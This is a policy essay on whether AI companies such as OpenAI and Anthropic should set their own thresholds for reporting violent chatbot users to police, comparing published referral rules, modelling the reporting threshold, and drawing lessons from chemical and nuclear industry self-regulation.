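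News of referrals is selective too. Reporters are more likely to learn of a referral when it leads to an arrest, as one did in Florida. The San Francisco case is an exception, because a newspaper obtained the police report even though police had made no arrest. If most referrals end with an officer deciding there is nothing to pursue, few will reach the news.

### What the companies have counted

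OpenAI appears to be the only large AI company to have published a count of referrals for violence, and it gave only one rounded figure, for one quarter. It said its referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo found that OpenAI supported this claim with links to two news reports, one about the Brazilian farmer and the other about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida.

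The Brazilian case seems to fall outside the quarter in question. The authorities released the farmer on August 13 after 54 days in custody, so they must have detained him around June 20. OpenAI would have had to make the referral before then, and the count of 200 starts in July. The case can still illustrate what referrals sometimes achieve, but it doesn't show how those 200 turned out.

OpenAI publishes much more exact figures on other matters. Its transparency page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026. The law requires companies to report such material. The page also lists 146 government requests for the content of conversations and 620 for other data. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for the second half of 2025 shows that the company disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 content requests, but only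 one of ten emergency requests.

These figures show that OpenAI can keep and publish careful counts of its dealings with the authorities, but none of them measures referrals for violence. A comparable table for violence would list how many conversations the software flagged, how many were reviewed by a person, how many led to a ban, and how many led to a referral.

Outsiders mostly have to count news stories to estimate how often Anthropic reports threats to the police. Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) links to an article by the technology site Tom's Hardware that described the sheriff's office case as at least the third such conversation to reach the police since August. That count includes only cases journalists had heard about, so the real number could be three or much higher.

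Even a complete table of flags, reviews and referrals would not give a failure rate, because it would not show what the users did afterwards. To calculate how often closed cases end in violence, someone would have to choose a period, perhaps a year after each decision, define what counts as an attack, and check whether the users committed one. Estimating the share of attackers whom a company missed would be harder, because someone would have to judge which of the people it referred would have attacked if the police had not intervened.

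Checking what became of unreported users would intrude on their privacy. A company would have to share the names of people it had decided not to report so that someone could compare them with arrest records. If the police did the comparison, the study would expose people the company had chosen to protect. An independent research body could do it under strict confidentiality, though many users would presumably object to that too. Some accounts also have no reliable name, and users who move or change their names would be hard to track.

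A cheaper study could test the company's decisions without following anyone. An outside panel would review a random sample of closed cases, with names removed and a few cases mixed in where the user later attacked someone. The panel would read only what the company's reviewers could read at the time and would not know how any case ended. If the panel often wanted to refer cases that the company had closed, the company's threshold would look too high or its reviewers too lax. If the panel also missed the real attackers, the company would be less to blame than the difficulty of telling from a conversation who is dangerous.

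OpenAI's first safety report, due in early 2027, is to include what the company calls "anonymized examples" of how violence-related harm appears on its service. These can't replace a random sample, because OpenAI will choose them and has an incentive to show the cases that went best. Lawsuits don't provide a representative sample either, since they bring out the cases that went worst.

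## What do the companies' own rules say?

Outsiders can see few of the decisions companies make about dangerous users, but they can read the companies' published rules. These rules are scattered across privacy policies, terms of service, help pages and blog posts, and most are a sentence or two long. OpenAI has published the most detail, and its wording has changed noticeably since the summer of 2025.

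### How OpenAI's wording changed

OpenAI described its referral rule in a notice of August 26, 2025, about two months after it banned the Tumbler Ridge account. OpenAI wrote that it "may refer" a case to the police if human reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", but it did not commit to doing so. It was "currently not referring" self-harm cases.

OpenAI had loosened its rule by February 26, 2026. In a letter that day to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote that a user no longer had to discuss "the target, means, and timing" of an attack before the company could refer the case (O'Leary, 2026).

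OpenAI repeated this to the public in its notice of April 28, 2026, with some differences. In August it had written that it "may refer" a case, but in April it wrote "we notify law enforcement" when there is an imminent and credible risk to others. It also wrote that a user might not "explicitly" discuss the target, means and timing, which suggests that reviewers can infer them from hints. The April notice neither repeats nor withdraws the statement about self-harm.

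The key noun also changed. According to O'Leary, the June 2025 account did not show "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI wrote of a threat in August and of a risk in April. A reviewer can point to a plan or a threat in a conversation, whereas a risk is an estimate of what someone may do later. Companies draft blog posts less carefully than lawyers draft statutes, so the new noun may be an accident, but it fits the change OpenAI announced deliberately.

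OpenAI kept the requirement that the danger be imminent, which is hard to apply to a user who never mentions a time. Suppose the man in Ohio had written that he had bought a rifle and that people at his old job would be sorry, but had not asked about the morning shift. A reviewer looking for a plan would find a weapon, a vague target and no date, and could easily close the file. Under the newer rule, the same reviewer may infer that the man could act soon because he bought the rifle recently, has just lost his job and returns to the subject every evening. OpenAI has not published which signs count or how many are needed, so two reviewers could follow the rule and reach opposite conclusions.

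O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account "if it were discovered today" is the best evidence that the new rule differs from the old one in practice, because the same messages would now lead to a different result. But she wrote with hindsight, and reviewers might still disagree about a similar account.

### Which promises OpenAI has kept

The letter also listed promises, which OpenAI made under pressure. Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, had threatened new legislation unless the company changed its approach quickly, according to *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*, an article from the Canadian technology news site BetaKit. In a video call with Solomon on March 4, Sam Altman agreed to further steps.

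OpenAI carried out some of its plans within weeks. In its April notice, it outlined the new referral criteria and promised a way for adults to name someone it could alert if they seemed to need support. It introduced this feature, Trusted Contact, on May 7. A week later, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones. In OpenAI's own tests of dangers to others that emerged across several conversations, ChatGPT's rate of safe responses improved by 52 percent.

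The summaries help ChatGPT decide how to answer. OpenAI does not say that it gives them to the people who review accounts. A note connecting messages from May and June might have helped whoever reviewed the Tumbler Ridge account.

OpenAI's promised direct line to the Canadian police is harder to verify. The technology news site The Next Web (2026) reported in April that OpenAI had set up a contact with the RCMP, but the letter it cited contains only a promise to do so. The contact may well exist by now, since arranging one is not difficult, but neither OpenAI nor the RCMP appears to have confirmed it.

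A review of old cases would reveal more about self-regulation. Solomon asked OpenAI to apply its new standards to previously flagged users and report anyone it had missed to the RCMP. He said in a statement that Altman had confirmed the company was doing this, according to *OpenAI makes changes to safeguard Canadians, says Solomon*, from the local news site Tumbler RidgeLines. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson described the call in more general terms and did not specifically confirm the review.

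OpenAI does not appear to have published a result. Even a single number would be useful, because it would show how many people went unreported under the old rule.

OpenAI also promised to get better at catching banned users who return. Solomon said the company would send a report on its new system, which he would ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute to examine. OpenAI wrote in the April notice that it takes steps to detect and stop new accounts, but no public evidence shows whether its system works better than the one that missed the shooter's second account. O'Leary promised that the company would periodically reassess how sensitive its automated flagging is, but outsiders cannot check that either.

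OpenAI partly met its promise of transparency about referrals eight months later, when it published its count for a single quarter.

The Next Web points out that all these changes are voluntary and that OpenAI can reverse them at any time. OpenAI might not have to announce a reversal, because it could tighten its investigators' unpublished criteria without anyone outside the company noticing.

### Eight conditions for a justified referral

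Comparing OpenAI's rule with its competitors' requires a standard for what a good rule would contain, and Cheon and colleagues proposed one in October 2026. They started from the theory of contextual integrity, which holds that people share information with expectations tied to the setting, and that moving it to another setting can violate those expectations. On this view, a company that passes a private chat to the police has to justify doing so.

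To work out what would justify a referral, they compared three sets of American rules that let someone break a confidence to prevent harm: the federal health privacy law HIPAA, the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act, and California's rules for psychotherapists. From these and some proposals of their own, they derived eight criteria, each classed as required, presumptive or recommended. A referral that fails a required criterion cannot be justified. One that fails a presumptive criterion can be justified only under a narrow exception that the company has published beforehand. A recommended criterion gives the user extra protection, but a referral can be justified without it.

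1. The danger is serious harm to life or physical safety (required).
2. The harm is about to happen (presumptive).
3. It is apparent which person, place or group is in danger (presumptive).
4. The decision rests on facts in the conversation, a person reviews the case before the referral, and the company has published what kinds of facts decide it (required).
5. The police receive only cases of danger to others, not self-harm (recommended).
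6. The company discloses what types of information it hands over and gives only what is necessary (required).
7. The state separately controls any use of the conversation to punish the user for the conversation itself (recommended).
8. The company publishes its criteria and procedure in advance (required) and tells the user about the referral once the danger has passed (recommended).

Cheon and colleagues did not grade companies on the seventh criterion because it is addressed to governments. The hardest choice was how to treat the second, imminence. All three sets of rules demand imminence or an emergency in some form, so it would normally have been a required condition. The researchers made it presumptive because a strict requirement would exclude someone who has bought a gun for an attack but has not chosen a date.

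Several invented users illustrate the criteria. One vents anger by writing "I want to kill them" but shows no sign of a weapon or preparation, so the company should not refer that user. It should refer a user who writes about harming a specific person tonight with a knife already at hand. Under the exception, the company may refer a user who has bought a gun for an attack but has not settled on a place or time, if a person confirms from the context that the user intends to attack and could realistically do it.

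This exception is narrower than OpenAI's current rule. The target or date can be missing, but there must still be concrete evidence of the means and preparations. Under OpenAI's rule, the target, means and timing can all be unstated, and the rule does not specify what reviewers must find instead. Cheon and colleagues warn that OpenAI may end up referring users for what they might do rather than for plans their conversations reveal. Most criticism of OpenAI since Tumbler Ridge has been that it reported too little, but its vague rule could also lead it to report too much.

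### What the six companies promise

Cheon and colleagues applied the criteria to 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, which they collected from October 9 to 12, 2026. Three of the researchers independently judged each company on the first six criteria and on each half of the eighth, making 48 judgments in total. All three agreed on 41, and they settled the other seven by majority. The table gives the results most relevant to the referral threshold and to who applies it.

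| Company | Limits referral to danger to life or physical safety? | Requires imminence? | States that a person decides? | Limits police referral to danger to others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, in its safety notice | Yes, in its safety notice | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | No; includes serious harm to property | No | No; "good-faith belief" only | No |
| Google | No; includes rights and property | No | No; people may read chats, but no stated link to referral | No; does not name a recipient |
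| Meta | No; includes property and fraud | No; an emergency is one ground among several | No; review may be automated or human | No |
| Microsoft | No; includes crimes against the company, staff or customers | No; an emergency is one ground among several | No; belief only | No |
| xAI | No; includes rights and property | No | No; staff may read chats, but no stated link to referral | No; does not name a recipient |

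Anthropic's rule is short and broad. Its privacy policy allows it to share data with the police when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". Its consumer terms also reserve the right to report users "at our sole discretion". Anthropic could cite either sentence for its report about the Florida woman who allegedly threatened a sheriff's office, but she could not have learned from either what would trigger a report. Brinsa complains that Anthropic had published no threshold for that report or the earlier one in San Francisco.

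Microsoft comes closer to stating a threshold. It says it sometimes gives the police "limited information" without a formal request, to prevent an emergency involving "danger of death or serious physical injury". That wording is almost identical to the American privacy statute's. Microsoft also reserves the right to report crimes against itself, its employees and its customers. It wrote this for the whole company, and it is not certain that it applies to its chatbot, Copilot.

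Meta lists seven situations in which it may share information with the police and others. One is an emergency "such as risk of death or imminent bodily harm", and the rest include fraud and violations of Meta's own terms. Meta also warns users that it may contact the police "based on our assessment", but doesn't say whether a person or a program makes it.

Google and xAI reveal the least. Google may share personal information to protect the "rights, property or safety" of itself, its users or the public. Elsewhere it lists school shootings and bomb threats as reasons to give information to a government agency, but only under a heading about emergency requests, so it is unclear whether Google would report a planned school shooting without a request. xAI, whose legal name is now SpaceXAI, may disclose what users write to protect the "personal safety" of "any person", but it does not specify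 who would receive the information.

None of the six companies disclosed which specific facts lead it to make a referral, and none requires an identifiable target. None promises to tell users about a referral, but five have a policy of notifying users when a government asks for their data, with exceptions. Google adds that after an emergency it notifies the user if it learns that the danger has passed. Users are therefore more likely to find out when the police ask about them than when the company reports them on its own initiative.

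Two of the companies disclose more about how they alert families and friends than about how they report to the police, which suggests that secrecy about procedure is avoidable. OpenAI tells users of Trusted Contact that a trained person reviews every alert, that it aims to finish the review in under an hour, and that the alert contains no transcript. Meta's staff check every conversation its software flags before the company alerts a teenager's parents, at least while it is improving the software. Yet Meta does not promise that a person will check a report before it goes to the police, though such a report can do the user much more harm than a message to a parent.

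These were the companies' rules as worded in mid-October. xAI updated its privacy policy during the study but didn't change the relevant passages. Anthropic scheduled a new usage policy for November 12, which mentions monitoring but sets no conditions for reporting users to outsiders. A revision of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on November 20. Its introduction warns that people who break the rules may lose access "or experience other penalties", which few readers would take to include being reported to the police. In November, Rijo was still citing the April notice for OpenAI's referral policy.

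### How much the comparison proves

All three evaluators agreed on 41 of 48 judgments, or 85 percent, but many of the judgments were easy. No company mentions telling users after a referral, for example, so the evaluators had little to disagree about. All seven disagreements concerned the seriousness of the harm, the information handed over or the advance notice, where the evaluators agreed on only 11 of 18 judgments. They were also using guidelines that they and their co-author had written. Another team might divide the categories differently, but it would probably still find no promise of human review in Google's policies.

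A larger limitation is that Cheon and colleagues studied what companies publish, not what they do. In the documents the researchers read, Anthropic does not say that a person decides on referrals, but people reviewed the Florida woman's messages before the company reported her. OpenAI promises human review, and people reviewed the Tumbler Ridge account. The table therefore shows what users could have known beforehand and which commitments an outsider could later accuse a company of breaking, but not which company makes the best decisions.

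OpenAI's lead also depends partly on which of its documents takes precedence. Its privacy policy, updated on September 10, 2026, allows it to share data with governments to protect its "rights or property", or when it decides "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms or the law. That is far broader than an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. The evaluators at first treated this broad wording as the scope of OpenAI's rule. They then decided that a document specifically about referrals should prevail over a general one, and judged the affected points again. Without that decision, OpenAI would lose its "yes" for both danger to life and imminence, and none of the six companies would be counted as limiting referrals in either way. The decision doesn't affect OpenAI's "yes" for promising that a person decides.

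Both documents can be accurate if the privacy policy sets out what OpenAI reserves the right to do and the April notice describes what it currently does. In that case the notice is the better guide to what will happen to a user this month, but it limits OpenAI only as long as the company chooses to follow it. Cheon and colleagues suggest adding a line to the privacy policy stating that referrals follow the safety notice. OpenAI updated the policy more than four months after publishing the notice and kept the broad wording.

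## Why might a company set the threshold in the wrong place?

OpenAI has loosened its referral rule since the Tumbler Ridge attack and says the new rule would have covered the account that the old one missed. The old rule may have been a good-faith mistake, since corrected. But critics of self-regulation argue that a company has lasting reasons to choose the wrong threshold, even if its staff are careful and mean well.

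One argument is that an attack mostly hurts people who are not the company's customers, while reporting someone has downsides for the company. The argument also assumes that outsiders cannot check the company's decisions, and that the executives with the final say have other things to protect, such as the company's reputation, and can change the rule whenever they like. If all of this is true, the threshold will tend to suit the company better than the public. Some of these premises have much better evidence than others.

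### What supports each premise

Even if some of the people killed in Tumbler Ridge used ChatGPT, that would have given them no influence over how OpenAI treated someone else's account. A customer who dislikes a chatbot's privacy rules can switch to a rival, but the supervisor at the Ohio warehouse can't, because he isn't the one using the product. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an externality, and they expect businesses to give it too little weight.

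If companies neglect harm to strangers, we would expect them to report threats against themselves more readily. Two of the few publicly known Anthropic referrals fit this pattern. One concerned the threat to its chief executive. The other appears in Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police*, published in December 2026. A man in South Korea had threatened Anthropic's headquarters while talking to Claude, and the company gave his messages and data to the FBI. Police visited him and found no dangerous materials. These cases are only weak evidence, because people who are angry at a chatbot may be especially likely to threaten the company that makes it, and Anthropic also reported the threat against a Florida sheriff's office.

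Reporting takes staff time, carries some legal risk and loses a company goodwill among users. When OpenAI disclosed that it might report chats to the police, the technology site Futurism collected furious reactions. Many readers objected that armed officers often make a mental health crisis worse. Futurism asked how OpenAI would stop someone from impersonating an enemy and typing threats to get the police to raid that person's home. However, no published data show that people left ChatGPT over this.

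A company's interest in not reporting can also coincide with a user's interest in being left alone. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a McGill University memo to two Canadian ministers, Owen and Hayes (2026) recount OpenAI's explanation for not reporting the Tumbler Ridge account. OpenAI said that "over-enforcement" could harm young people, for example if police showed up unannounced at their door. Owen and Hayes call this concern "not entirely unreasonable". An outsider cannot tell whether it motivated OpenAI's caution or only served to justify it.

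The best-supported premise is that outsiders cannot check what companies do. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that OpenAI's October announcement did not break down the company's referrals, define the "warning signs" that make ChatGPT more cautious, or say how many accounts had been banned or paused. In February, Canada's AI minister had to summon executives to Ottawa to find out how their safety rules worked. Owen and Hayes argue that a regulator with authority over chatbots would already have known.

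Secrecy also weakens a company's incentive to choose a good rule. Parents and schools cannot pick the chatbot with the better referral threshold if nobody can compare thresholds. A company that pays for careful human review therefore gains little over a rival that doesn't, at least until something goes wrong.

The claim about other aims is harder to establish. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege that executives overruled the investigators to protect OpenAI's image, which the company denies. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) quotes Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, who said it was "completely untrue" that political or public relations factors play a part in these decisions. His response also gives some indication of who is in charge, since he said that the investigations team and the legal department report to him.

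Even if Kwon is right, the investigators answer to an executive responsible for the company's strategy. This is normal, since every team in a business eventually answers to someone with commercial duties, but it means that whoever has the final say also has those duties. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining safety systems are "the same people who make money from it". He was describing the arrangement, not offering evidence about the June 2025 decision.

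A company can set the threshold in the wrong place without being dishonest. Bélisle-Pipon (2026), one of OpenAI's harshest critics, writes in *OpenAI’s Bid to Avoid Regulation After Tumbler Ridge Is Working* that the company is not acting in bad faith. He sees it as a "rational private entity" that offers politicians as little as it can while keeping as much freedom as possible.

OpenAI can change its rule without anyone's approval, and has already done so. Bélisle-Pipon asks who updated the threshold after the attack, by what criteria and subject to what review. He calls the result "the same unaccountable architecture with a faster trigger". So far, though, all the announced changes have made referrals easier, and OpenAI made them faster than most legislatures could have. Critics have shown that the company could quietly make referrals harder once public attention fades, but they haven't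 shown that it has.

### How likely must an attack be?

A simple model shows how these incentives could move the threshold. Let *p* be the chance that a user will carry out an attack if nobody intervenes. Let *S* be the harm that a referral is expected to avert if the user is a real attacker, and *F* the cost of a false alarm. The expected benefit of a referral is *p* × *S*, and its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. The benefit is larger when

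*p* > *F* / (*S* + *F*).

*S* is smaller than the total harm an attack would do, because the police may fail to prevent the attack. If an attack would do 4,000 units of harm and a referral would prevent one attack in four, *S* is 1,000. *F* includes the danger and fright of a police visit, the user's loss of privacy and the officers' wasted time.

The table gives three examples, all with invented values of *S* and *F*. The last column shows the number of false alarms for each real attacker among users exactly at the threshold.

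| Illustration | *S* | *F* | Report when *p* exceeds | False alarms per attacker at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society, counting everyone's harm | 1,000 | 10 | about 1% | 100 |
| A company that feels little of the harm from attacks | 10 | 5 | about 33% | 2 |
| A company that faces large lawsuits over attacks and is immune for false alarms | 50 | 0.1 | about 0.2% | 500 |

Suppose the man in Ohio has bought a rifle and asked about the morning shift, so reviewers think there is a 5 percent chance that he will attack the warehouse. Reporting him would be better for society, but a company that would bear little of the harm from an attack would not do it. If he had only complained about his old boss, the reviewers might put the chance at 0.5 percent. It would then be better for society to leave him alone, but a company afraid of lawsuits would report him.

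Failing to report the man at 5 percent does society 40.5 units of net harm (0.05 × 1,000 minus 0.95 × 10), while reporting him at 0.5 percent does about 5 (0.995 × 10 minus 0.005 × 1,000). One missed report is therefore as bad as about eight needless ones. But people who complain about a former boss surely outnumber people who have also bought a rifle and asked about shifts by much more than eight to one, so a company that reports too much could easily do more harm in total than one that reports too little.

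The threshold depends only on the ratio of *S* to *F*. A company that felt just 1 percent of both harms would have an *S* of 10 and an *F* of 0.1, and would choose the same 1 percent threshold as society. Critics therefore need to show that the company feels a smaller share of the harm from attacks than of the harm from false alarms, not just that attacks hurt outsiders. In the second row of the table, the company feels 1 percent of the harm from attacks and half of the harm from false alarms.

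That imbalance is plausible for a company nobody has sued. A user it wrongly reports may cancel a subscription and complain in public, but most users it wrongly fails to report never attack anyone, and the company hears nothing more about them. Lawsuits over attacks change this by raising the *S* that the company feels. A false alarm may also do the company little harm, at least in the United States, where the emergency exception in the privacy statute protects a disclosure made in good faith even if the user turns out to be harmless.

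One would expect the sharp rise in OpenAI's referrals whether the company had moved from the second row toward the third or from the second row to the first, where the threshold is roughly right.

Opponents of mandatory reporting, like critics of self-regulation, argue that companies would have bad incentives. Diab argues in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that a legal duty would give companies a strong incentive to "err on the side of caution" and send the police many ambiguous cases. In the model, a penalty for silence raises the felt *S* and leaves the felt *F* unchanged. Bad incentives can produce too few reports or too many, so a lawmaker who wants to correct them has to consider both *S* and *F*.

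The model leaves out a good deal. No reviewer can reliably distinguish a 0.5 percent chance from a 5 percent chance by reading a conversation, and there is no sign that any company makes such calculations. *S* also depends on the number of referrals, because police who receive more have less time for each. And the model covers only conversations that someone has already read. A company with a perfect threshold could still miss most attackers if it set its software to flag very little, and the same incentives affect how much it chooses to flag.

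### Do reputation and lawsuits already correct the problem?

A defender of self-regulation can argue that companies have to care about victims because public failures damage their reputations. OpenAI's chief executive apologized to a grieving town, and the company rewrote its rule within weeks of the attack. PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* describes state attorneys general investigating the company while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, a time when few businesses would want investors to read about their connection to a mass shooting.

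Public pressure on companies is real, but it is a poor guide to where the threshold should be. It comes after people have died, and only if someone connects the attacker to an account. It also depends on what most recently made people angry. Futurism's readers were furious that OpenAI might call the police, and a few months later the public was furious that it hadn't. A company that follows public anger will raise its threshold after one scandal and lower it after the next, with no reason to stop at the right level.

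OpenAI changed its rule under pressure from Canada's government, which was threatening to legislate, as well as from customers and newspapers. Companies may behave better when a government is about to regulate them, so the episode is a poor argument for ruling out regulation. Lawsuits could apply steadier pressure, but how much depends on whether courts recognise a duty to warn.

The defender makes a better point in arguing that one error proves little, since even a perfect rule would leave some attackers unreported. Suppose 10,000 users each have a 0.5 percent chance of carrying out an attack. Under the values used for society above, the company should report none of them, yet about 50 would attack someone. The threshold would still have been right even if journalists found alarming messages in all 50 accounts.

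The Tumbler Ridge case therefore cannot show by itself that OpenAI had a bad incentive. Documents about how the company chose its threshold would be more revealing. Edelson PC, the law firm that represents the plaintiffs, asks on its web page *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* whether the policy took account of "the risk of not reporting" or only the risk of reporting too much. The firm was looking for clients when it wrote this, but it is the right question. OpenAI's public remarks show that it thought about frightened young users, but not how much weight, if any, it gave to potential victims.

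Geist raises a different objection in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*. He argues that people should judge OpenAI by its processes and whether it followed them, and notes that the company did not ignore the account. This standard is attractive because it protects reviewers from being judged in hindsight.

Checking whether the staff followed a sound process is a fair way to judge the reviewers but not the threshold they apply. Suppose a company's threshold is 33 percent, and its staff read every message in an account, consult a psychologist and conclude that the user has a 20 percent chance of attacking. They close the file, as the procedure requires. Nobody has been careless, yet the company has left a very dangerous person unreported. A sound process helps the staff estimate *p*, but someone still has to choose the threshold to compare it with.

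Geist partly recognises this in his proposal. He would require companies to publish their standards for escalating a case and yearly totals of their disclosures to the authorities. If the standards then looked too strict, he would have the government develop uniform requirements. He opposes rushing to lower the threshold after a shooting, but he does not think companies should always make the final decision on it.

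### Who should choose, if the company chooses well?

All of these arguments are about whether companies decide badly. If an audit found that OpenAI's threshold was almost exactly what the public would want, the incentive argument would be much weaker. Some critics would still object, because they believe public authorities should make these decisions even if a company would make them well.

Owen and Hayes accept that OpenAI's concern about frightening young people with needless police visits has some merit, but write that "it cannot be a company's unilateral call". They want a regulatory framework to set the conditions and thresholds openly and "with democratic accountability". Bélisle-Pipon wants Parliament to define the thresholds with help from mental health professionals, privacy experts and the police, and an independent body to assess flagged conversations.

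The best case for their view starts from the fact that expertise can't settle the values of *S* and *F*. A psychologist may be able to estimate that a user has a 2 percent chance of attacking someone. Whether that justifies sending officers to the user's home depends on how many innocent people a society is willing to frighten to stop one attacker. One citizen might accept 20 false alarms for each attacker, which implies a threshold of almost 5 percent. Another might accept 200, which implies about 0.5 percent. Neither has miscalculated. People who disagree about how to share a serious risk, but must all live under the same rule, have a claim to settle the disagreement through institutions whose leaders they can vote out.

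A referral also involves the power of the state. The police act for the state, and people cannot refuse to deal with them as they might refuse to deal with a business. In Tumbler Ridge, an American company's private rule determined what the Canadian police would hear about a Canadian resident. Canadians had no vote on that rule and did not know what it said. Even if OpenAI had happened to choose a good rule, Canadians would not have been governing themselves.

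Bélisle-Pipon adds that a company that controls the rule also influences what people argue about. After the attack, OpenAI offered to watch its users more closely and report more of them. He says this regulates the people who use AI but not how companies design and test their chatbots. A legislature might have started by asking why ChatGPT kept discussing an attack on a shopping mall after refusing to. He warns that if Canada accepted OpenAI's offer, it would make self-regulation the norm that later companies could cite.

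The best reply is that democratic societies have always left most decisions about calling the police to private parties. A landlord who overhears a threat may report it or not, and people don't take this to mean that Parliament has lost control of policing. Legislators in the United States and Canada chose to permit emergency disclosures without requiring them, so the company's discretion also has a democratic basis. The police, who are accountable to the public, still decide how to act on a report.

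A company that makes its own decisions can also protect users from the state. If a government decides which private remarks companies must pass to the police, a worse government can later add remarks about protests or strikes. Owen and Hayes share some of this worry, warning that mandatory reporting would require companies to monitor and disclose private conversations on a scale that "sits uneasily" with Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms. Diab would prefer governments to negotiate voluntary standards with the companies, drawing on police and medical expertise.

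The comparison with the landlord is weaker than it looks, because he makes one decision about one tenant's threat, while OpenAI applies a rule to hundreds of millions of people. That makes its rule much more like a law than a neighbour's judgement. The permission in the American statute long predates chatbots, so it is weak evidence that the public has considered the matter. Diab's voluntary standards would bring in outside advice, but a minister and a chief executive could agree on them in private, and the company could abandon them later.

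The fear of a worse government is harder to answer, and it affects what form public authority should take. Legislators can control the threshold without requiring companies to report anything. They could forbid referrals below a certain level of danger, or have a regulator approve each company's rule, as under supervised self-regulation. Someone who accepts the democratic argument can therefore still reject mandatory reporting.

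Legislators might also set the threshold in the wrong place. Voters hear about attacks but seldom about false alarms, so politicians, like companies afraid of lawsuits, have reason to prefer too many reports to too few, especially in the weeks after a shooting. Anyone who wants the public to decide because companies have bad incentives therefore needs to show that legislators have better ones. But people who think the decision is rightfully the public's can accept that legislators may get it wrong, as long as voters can see the rule and have it changed.

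## How has self-regulation worked elsewhere?

Chatbot companies have not been reporting users to the police for long enough to show whether self-regulation works. Other industries have applied their own safety rules for decades, and researchers have measured the results in some of them.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the chemical industry. The main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt its codes, which listed more than 100 practices for preventing pollution, avoiding accidents and dealing with neighbours.

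The codes prescribed practices but set no targets for results. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each chief executive signed a yearly self-assessment, which no outsider had to check. When King and Lenox wrote in 2000, the association had never expelled a member for failing to follow the codes, and a board member had described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". OpenAI's referral rule likewise describes a procedure but sets no target for how many dangerous users the company should catch and no limit on how many harmless ones it may report.

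King and Lenox used a federal register of toxic releases to find out whether members cut their pollution faster than other firms. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they measured how far each plant's emissions were above or below their estimate of what was normal for a plant of its size in its branch of the industry.

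Members were dirtier than comparable firms when the programme began, and they then improved more slowly. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, but that test relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The safest conclusion is that they found no sign that membership helped. The whole industry's emissions fell by nearly half in those years, so a member could truthfully advertise large cuts even though non-members had made them too.

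Dirty firms had more reason to join, so it is hard to compare members with non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dealt with this in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* by using instrumental variables. The method relies on something that affects whether a firm joins but has no separate effect on pollution at the plant under study. One of their instruments was the characteristics of the firm's other plants. If a firm joined because of a notorious factory in Texas, for instance, its decision had little to do with a factory in Iowa that had drawn little attention, so the Iowa factory is a fairer test of what joining does.

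A 2013 study of 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Plants in general were cutting pollution by about 4 percent a year, so members' plants were almost four years behind where they would otherwise have been. King and Lenox suggest this was because membership made a dirty firm harder to tell from a clean one, which took some of the pressure off the dirty firm.

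The same two economists found a much more favourable result on accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that participation prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69.3 percent reduction. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was 0.66 accidents, which still saved $180 million a year.

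The difference may arise because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and attracts reporters, while routine emissions drift over people who may never learn what they breathed. In threat referral, a missed attacker is like the explosion, at least once someone finds the chat logs, and false alarms are like the emissions. If the chemical industry is a guide, AI companies left to regulate themselves may get better at avoiding failures that make the news and neglect harm spread thinly over many users.

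From 2005 the association required members to get third-party certification, but this did not obviously fix the programme. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no statistically significant effect on accidents. An inspector can certify that a company has a waste-reduction programme without checking whether the programme reduces waste. An auditor could likewise confirm that a chatbot company's reviewers follow their criteria without checking whether the criteria identify dangerous people.

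### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Its inspection teams, which include experienced staff from other operators, visit each plant about every two years, watch people at work and grade what they see. The chief executives learn one another's grades, so the head of a badly run company has to face the others. The industry's insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

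The political scientist Joseph Rees, who published the best-known study of the institute in 1994, concluded that it had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox draw on Rees to explain why it did better than Responsible Care. They note that it had fewer members and that government regulation limited the competition between them. It also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". By 2000 the institute had twice given the commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

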